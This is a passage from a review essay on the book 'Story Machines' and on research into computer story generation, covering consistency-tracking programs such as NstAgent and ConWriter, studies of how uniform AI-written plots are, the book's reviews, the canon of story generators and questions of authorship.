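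Wan and Chen's program, NstAgent, is one answer. A language model first writes an outline, which then stays fixed, and writes the story chapter by chapter. After each chapter it updates a structured record with three parts:

- the current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition of each character
- past events that may matter later and are not in the outline
- promises to the reader that the story has not yet kept, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question

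When the model writes the next chapter, it has the outline and this record, but not the earlier chapters unless it retrieves them. The record serves much the same purpose as MEXICA's emotional links and tensions, but it is in ordinary language, and the language model updates it.

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods did not differ significantly at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, the length of a novel, NstAgent had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words and the summary method had 9.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 7.2 and 11.8, and a 100,000-word story cost about $1.32. An AI judge gave NstAgent's novels more than 9 out of 10 for writing quality, but no human readers took part.

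*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer still to the older programs. It gives each scene preconditions, required results and forbidden changes, much like the actions in a planner, and checks the draft against them before continuing. For 3,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut contradictions from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. With only 20 stories per method, that means the total fell from about ten contradictions to about one. For GPT-5, it fell from about two to about one.

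Keeping a symbolic record does not always make a story more consistent. Wan and Chen also tested DOME, which stores a story's facts as a network of entities and relations, rather like the one in Klein's Novel Writer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME made about 3,500 calls to the model per story. Its stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story at once.

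The book's forecast that symbolic AI and language models would be combined came true within four years of its publication. These combined systems use symbolic records to keep track of story details for a language model that can already tell a story. But they contain no theory of how a writer thinks, which was the part of symbolic AI that interested Sharples and Pérez y Pérez most.

### Revising a draft

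GPT-3 produced one word after another and never went back. In terms of Sharples's theory of writing, it was all engagement and no reflection.

Later models can reread and correct their own writing if they have the tools to do so. NstAgent lets the model open earlier chapters, search them, and replace a passage that contradicts another. When Wan and Chen took these tools away, contradictions in 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 8.4 to 9.8 per 10,000 words. ConWriter has the model rewrite only the offending sentences, and rejects the scene if the problem remains after a set number of attempts.

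Sharples's claim that the models cannot examine their own writing no longer holds for this kind of checking. But a human novelist may also decide halfway through a book that the wrong person is the murderer, and change the plot to suit. NstAgent cannot do that because its outline is fixed before the first chapter and its correction tool is only for factual and continuity errors. These are limits of the program, so they don't show whether the underlying model could revise a plot well.

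### The same stories again

A language model, unlike MEXICA, does not check its plots against earlier stories unless somebody adds such a step, and it favors likely continuations.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared 10,272 published human stories with stories that five models wrote from prompts based on them. The 61,608 stories averaged about 4,750 words. An AI model coded each one for 304 features, such as whether it has subplots or flashbacks. A classifier using only narrative features, and no stylistic ones, told human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (a measure that gives both groups equal weight).

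| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Among the rarest 10% of all the stories | 7.1% | 24.7% |

Editing the prose made little difference. Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults from 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, because the plots stayed the same.

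The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human authors never had to work from a prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel avoided this problem in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) by using Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from prompts that other users post. They gave ten models the same 44 prompts. Annotators read a reference story and decided which of two other stories was closer to it. When a model wrote the reference, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. Even when a human wrote the reference, they chose the AI story over another human story 73% of the time, though this result comes from only 11 sets of stories.

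Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as a drift toward an average story. The best models' stories come close to what any one person might write, but people's stories differ from one another much more than the models' do. Telling the models what to avoid didn't help much, and neither did raising the temperature, which makes unusual words more likely but evidently not unusual plots.

Most of this evidence relies on AI to do the coding. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which audits such measures, warns that automated ones may miss distinctions human readers notice. But the human annotators in Hamburg's study agreed with each other 86% of the time, and their choices support the same conclusion. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) sums up earlier research as finding AI literature "both shallow and narrow". The fine-tuning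 experiments cast doubt on "shallow", at least for short passages, but "narrow" still seems right.

### Writing assistants and machine narrators

In the 1980s Sharples worked on a program called Writer's Assistant, which never got very far. He told Furze he was excited by the prospect of a powerful companion for writers. The person would explore ideas, arguments and different directions for a story, while the AI handled the wording. The evidence on plots suggests this division of labor is sensible, since the models are now much better at prose than at thinking of an unusual story.

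Many people let the AI do both. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it. Such figures may be too low, because Pangram recognized only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

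The authors also hoped for stories that a person would not write. *Story Machines* ends with one by "File Explorer", a process that comes into being in a computer's file system. According to Furze, it explores the folders with curiosity and excitement, and finishes "grateful that a user had enabled its adventure to happen". On the BJKS Podcast, Pérez y Pérez credited Sharples with the idea of a computer telling stories about its experience on the internet. Pérez y Pérez wanted MEXICA to have its own style, which some readers would like knowing it came from a computer, rather than to pass for a human author.

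Readers may be open to stories told from a machine's point of view. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labelling short stories as human or AI-written made no reliable difference to their ratings, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But a story labelled as AI-written is not necessarily told from a machine's point of view. File Explorer's curiosity and gratitude are also borrowed from human characters.

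### What a language model is a model of

In their 2023 paper, Montfort and Pérez y Pérez write that large language models do not "know" anything about plots, narrative or even grammar, and "just 'know' what word is likely to come next". They argue that these systems are therefore not models of how people write or tell stories.

The statement about knowledge confuses what a model outputs with how it arrives at the output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model had activated representations of possible final words, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model produced one word at a time, but it was planning how the line would end, so "just" the next word is not an accurate description. Planning a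 couplet is still far simpler than planning a plot.

The conclusion about human writing does not depend on that statement, and it still holds. MEXICA has settings for things like the pace of a story. Curveship, Montfort's program for telling a given plot in different ways, has settings for who narrates and in what order. Each of these settings represents an idea about writing or narrative, so changing it tests the idea. A language model's temperature setting doesn't represent such an idea, and the model could write a masterpiece without showing how a human novelist writes one.

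Montfort and Pérez y Pérez also object that companies keep their models closed and constantly change them. The version of ChatGPT they had used was no longer available when their paper came out, so nobody could repeat their experiment. This objection applies only to some models. Thennal D K and Hatzel used OLMo, an open model available at several stages of its training, so they could compare the stories it produced at each stage. Their comparison resembles the experiment in which Pérez y Pérez and Sharples switched off MEXICA's reflection, but it tests the effects of a training method rather than a theory of how people write.

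## Reviews of the book and its use by scholars

The reviews of *Story Machines* appeared between July and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and were mostly favorable. The publisher's page for the book carries four endorsements, which are advertising. In one, Arthur I. Miller, who has also written on AI and creativity, calls the book "masterful". Another is by Montfort, who had worked with Pérez y Pérez on story programs since 2008.

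### The reviews of 2022

The most prominent review was Stephanie Dick's *The new storytellers* (2022), published in *Science* on 26 August. Dick, of Simon Fraser University in Canada, praised the book's wealth of examples. It contains nearly 100 machine-made stories, which show readers what each method produces, and it also includes several invitations to try a method. The examples are a strength because a method's description can sound much better than its results. TALE-SPIN's planning, for instance, sounds more impressive than its story about John Bear eating blueberries. Dick also liked the computer-written prose that Sharples and Pérez y Pérez included in their own text, as a reminder that reading may change when it is unclear who wrote what.

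Leon Furze, a teacher of English in Australia, enjoyed the book, although it was a history and he had expected one about the future of AI after hearing Sharples discuss that on a podcast. He found it accessible because it puts the narrative ahead of the technical details, and he recommended its simple story generators for the classroom.

The history also surprised Benjamin James Kuper-Smith, who hosts the BJKS Podcast. He had trained in psychology and neuroscience, partly at University College London, where many of DeepMind's researchers came from. He had assumed that machine learning was the only way to make a computer write stories. Pérez y Pérez answered that the book's goal was to correct this impression, which he blamed on press coverage that makes two or three companies look like the whole field. He later gave a talk on the book at the University of Bergen, titled *Narrative generation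 is much more than GPT* (Center for Digital Narrative).

In *Story Machines, well worth a read by two experts in the field*, Donald Clark (2022) welcomed a book by two people with decades of experience, because most commentators treated AI writing as if it had come out of nowhere. He expected GPT-3 to matter more for non-fiction than for stories, because it was poor at length and rational plots. He also complained that people who discuss storytelling rarely define it. Some mean a grammar underlying all language, others the short narratives people keep in memory, and others complete works with complex structures.

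Clark also questioned the "cult of 'storytelling'". Drawing on Jonathan Gottschall's *The Story Paradox*, he argued that people seek out stories that confirm what they already believe, and that there may already be too many of them. His example is *Lord of the Flies*, which schools have taught for decades, although a group of boys who were actually marooned on an island for more than a year got on rather well. Machines could add to the excess, or they could produce stories free of some human prejudices. Clark is criticizing a fashion more than the book, but his criticism bears on the book's question of how programs that write stories to persuade will affect society.

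In the literary magazine *PN Review*, *on How Computers Have Become Creative Writers* (2022) calls the book an "informed and intriguing study". The reviewer is probably Nicolas Tredell, whom the contents list for Carcanet Press's *PN Review 267* (2022) credits with a piece on computers as poets. The review opens with Chateaubriand's remark that he was only a machine for making books. It recalls that the critic F. R. Leavis claimed to know that a computer could not write a poem, and calls this "cognitive hubris". The reviewer agrees with Sharples and Pérez y Pérez that machines cannot quite make books yet, but no longer finds the idea improbable.

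### Freedman's objection

The sharpest criticism of the book is one sentence in Terry Freedman's *Book review* (2022). Freedman found the book detailed and enjoyable but "not entirely convincing", and he thought that AI reveals more about how computers emulate the creative process than about the process itself. The magazine *Teach Secondary* had printed a slightly different version, and Freedman later published the two together. The magazine's editor softened "AI" to "AI applications typically" and cut a remark that the book deals mainly with fiction, not creative non-fiction. Routledge quotes the opening paragraph of the magazine version, which calls the book fascinating, and stops just before the criticism.

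Freedman doesn't develop the objection, but the argument for it is familiar from MEXICA. Even if a program writes successfully, people may not write the same way, and a researcher who looks inside the program will find only the method its programmer chose.

Part of what Sharples told Furze works as a reply to Freedman, though he was not responding to Freedman. He compared programs such as MEXICA to the models that weather forecasters and economists use, because researchers can experiment on them. He added that whatever such a program still lacks shows what is special about human creativity.

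A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but removing a part of MEXICA shows only what that part does in MEXICA. To learn whether writers have anything like it, researchers would need to compare the program with writers at work, for example by recording when the writers pause and what they change. The 2001 evaluation cannot answer Freedman because its evidence was readers' ratings of finished stories.

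Researchers can still draw predictions about people from MEXICA. For example, they could test whether pairs of human writers also do best when they share only some of their knowledge, as two copies of the program did.

Sharples's point about what programs lack is weaker, because a gap in one program may just mean that nobody has filled it yet. In 2001, a researcher using this reasoning could have concluded from MEXICA's ready-made sentences that the ability to write fluent prose was uniquely human, but language models can now do it too.

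Pérez y Pérez made the bolder claim on the BJKS Podcast, based on MEXICA, that representing relationships through emotions is essential for making sense of the world. A working program can show that a method is sufficient for a task, but not that it is essential. TALE-SPIN and MINSTREL built stories mainly from goals, so emotional links are not essential even for making a plot.

Freedman's objection leaves out the possibility that people can learn about stories from a program even if they learn little about authors. Marie-Laure Ryan makes this distinction for TALE-SPIN. She considers the program a "questionable model of the creative process", because it invents events in chronological order, whereas writers often start from a dramatic conflict and work out what led to it. But she thinks it is valuable for showing how much knowledge even a simple tale depends on. In its most detailed mode,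 TALE-SPIN states both that Tom Bee is in his beehive and that Tom knows he is in his beehive. No reader needs to be told this, but without such facts the program would crash or produce absurdities.

Montfort and Pérez y Pérez give a more technical example, from Montfort's program Curveship, of a modest result about narrative rather than about computers. The French theorist Gérard Genette wrote of "distance" in narration, which is small when the narrator is hardly noticeable and the details are plentiful. He treated distance as separate from other aspects of narration, such as speed. Curveship can make a narration seem more or less distant by changing only those other aspects, which suggests that distance is a combination of them.

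Freedman is therefore largely right about the creative process. Sharples explains how a program could help people study it, but most of the evidence so far comes from programs and their stories, and too little comes from writers.

### The canon of story generators

Montfort and Pérez y Pérez call *Story Machines* the first book to give a historical overview of computer systems that do creative writing. Pérez y Pérez co-wrote the book, and Montfort had endorsed it. Their claim applies only to books, and their paper lists five earlier surveys published as articles.

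In June 2026 Montfort and Kusnick listed the book and three articles as surveys of story generators, and said the programs these surveys regularly cover form a canon. They discuss eleven canonical programs, including Novel Writer, TALE-SPIN, MINSTREL, MEXICA and DAYDREAMER (1987). The main character in DAYDREAMER responds to a romantic rejection by imagining that nicer clothes would have helped, or by dreaming of revenge through fame. Most of the eleven were designed to generate plots, with little attention to wording.

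Montfort and Kusnick argue that researchers should also study programs from art, literature, games and commercial software, because these can contain genuine models of narrative. One such program, *Story Machine*, shares the book's name. Released for home computers in 1982 and 1983, it animated sentences typed by children, and some versions could also generate stories. It let anything act on anything else, so its world was animist, whether or not anyone intended that.

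Their best example is Montfort's own *Through the Park*, a tiny program that holds 25 sentences of a modern Little Red Riding Hood and deletes all but eight at random. It has no characters with goals and no record of events. Yet a story that keeps the girl's smile but loses the police siren may seem erotic, while another selection is horrific, because the reader supplies whatever is missing. A history limited to planners and story grammars would barely cover this effect.

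It would be wrong to conclude that *Story Machines* is such a history. Montfort and Kusnick do not say that it leaves out any particular program, and it has a chapter on storyworlds as well as material on clockwork, Surrealism and games. Their own selection is not neutral either, as Montfort wrote programs in both the canonical and the neglected groups, and they admit that their perspective is "still biased".

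They are also rebuilding old generators as small, readable Python programs. They had finished four by June 2026, including *Story Machine*, *Through the Park* and GESTER. Unlike writing a history, rebuilding a system requires the programmer to decide exactly how it worked, and often which of several versions to rebuild.

### Who counts as the author

Hongisto (2026), a literary scholar at the University of Helsinki, cites *Story Machines* in *Striving towards automated writing* to explain that computer scientists build story generators because they want to model the human mind and find out what makes people creative. She then examines how such researchers write about authorship. Her sample, which does not include *Story Machines*, consists of six reviews of the field and 17 other publications, mostly from the preceding decade.

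None of these publications defines authorship, but in practice they treat it as a technical question of who or what produced each part of the text. Researchers boast of reducing the "authorial burden", meaning the work people put into a story, and they usually name the program as the writer. According to Hongisto, this leaves out the author's responsibility for the work as a whole.

Hongisto shows how misleading the labels "human" and "machine" can be with Suspenser, a program that arranges events to create suspense. Its developers drew up 57 possible events, had the program and a human author build stories from them, and asked readers to compare the results. Both sets of stories depended on the developers' events, so the labels describe only the last step. In another study, the researchers said they had no control over the substance of their program's stories because the user supplied a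 single word as a prompt. But they had chosen the training data and the kind of writing they wanted, and Hongisto thinks this could make them co-authors.

Poets who use computers often take a different view. Allison Parrish never credits a program as an author and considers herself responsible for the content of any generated text she publishes.

Hongisto also thinks that researchers are too quick to reject odd results because they want their programs to sound human. One program generated a story about a woman who, while cutting her nails, "cut her finger and cut her finger", then cut it again. Its developers presented the repetition as a failure. Hongisto finds it chilling because it suggests self-harm. Someone who chose to publish the story for that reason would be doing part of an author's job, even without changing a word.

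Hongisto's distinction helps in judging the subtitle of *Story Machines*, "How Computers Have Become Creative Writers", though she does not discuss it. If a writer is whatever produces the text, the subtitle is fair, at least for language models. It fits MEXICA less well, because the program chooses the events but people wrote its sentences. If a writer must also answer for the work, none of these programs qualifies. Pérez y Pérez's own practice is consistent with this definition, since he published the program's stories under his own name in *MEXICA: 20 Years – 20 Stories*.

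On the BJKS Podcast, Pérez y Pérez said that creativity has no universal definition, and that the usual one, something new that is also interesting or useful, has problems. He declined to rank programs by creativity. The book's subtitle, "How Computers Have Become Creative Writers", is a stronger claim, and it may mislead readers about the purpose of MEXICA. Kuper-Smith, the host, had filled his copy with notes but still believed that the program's main purpose was to write stories until Pérez y Pérez corrected him.

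### The technical companion

Pérez y Pérez and Sharples first planned a single book of 100 to 150 pages, *Creativity in Computers: Computer-Based Storytellers*, which they expected to finish by 31 May 2002. Oxford University Press later published their 224-page *An Introduction to Narrative Generators* (Pérez y Pérez and Sharples, 2023), which explains how story-generating programs work in more detail than *Story Machines* does.

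The Oxford book is organized by technique, starting with templates. It then covers problem solving from a character's perspective, including a chapter on designing such a generator. It also covers planning from the author's perspective. Ryan draws much the same contrast between TALE-SPIN and MINSTREL. Later chapters build up from a single artificial neuron to deep networks, and MEXICA has its own chapter. The book closes by considering how story generators affect society.

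The publisher says that readers need little or no background in computer science, but Pérez y Pérez said on the podcast that they should have some knowledge, though they need not be experts. David Longman, an independent academic whose comment the publisher quotes, liked the gradual progression from templates, which he compared to online forms. Among scholars, Montfort and Kusnick cite the book for the claim that MINSTREL was the first program to explicitly model the process of creative writing.
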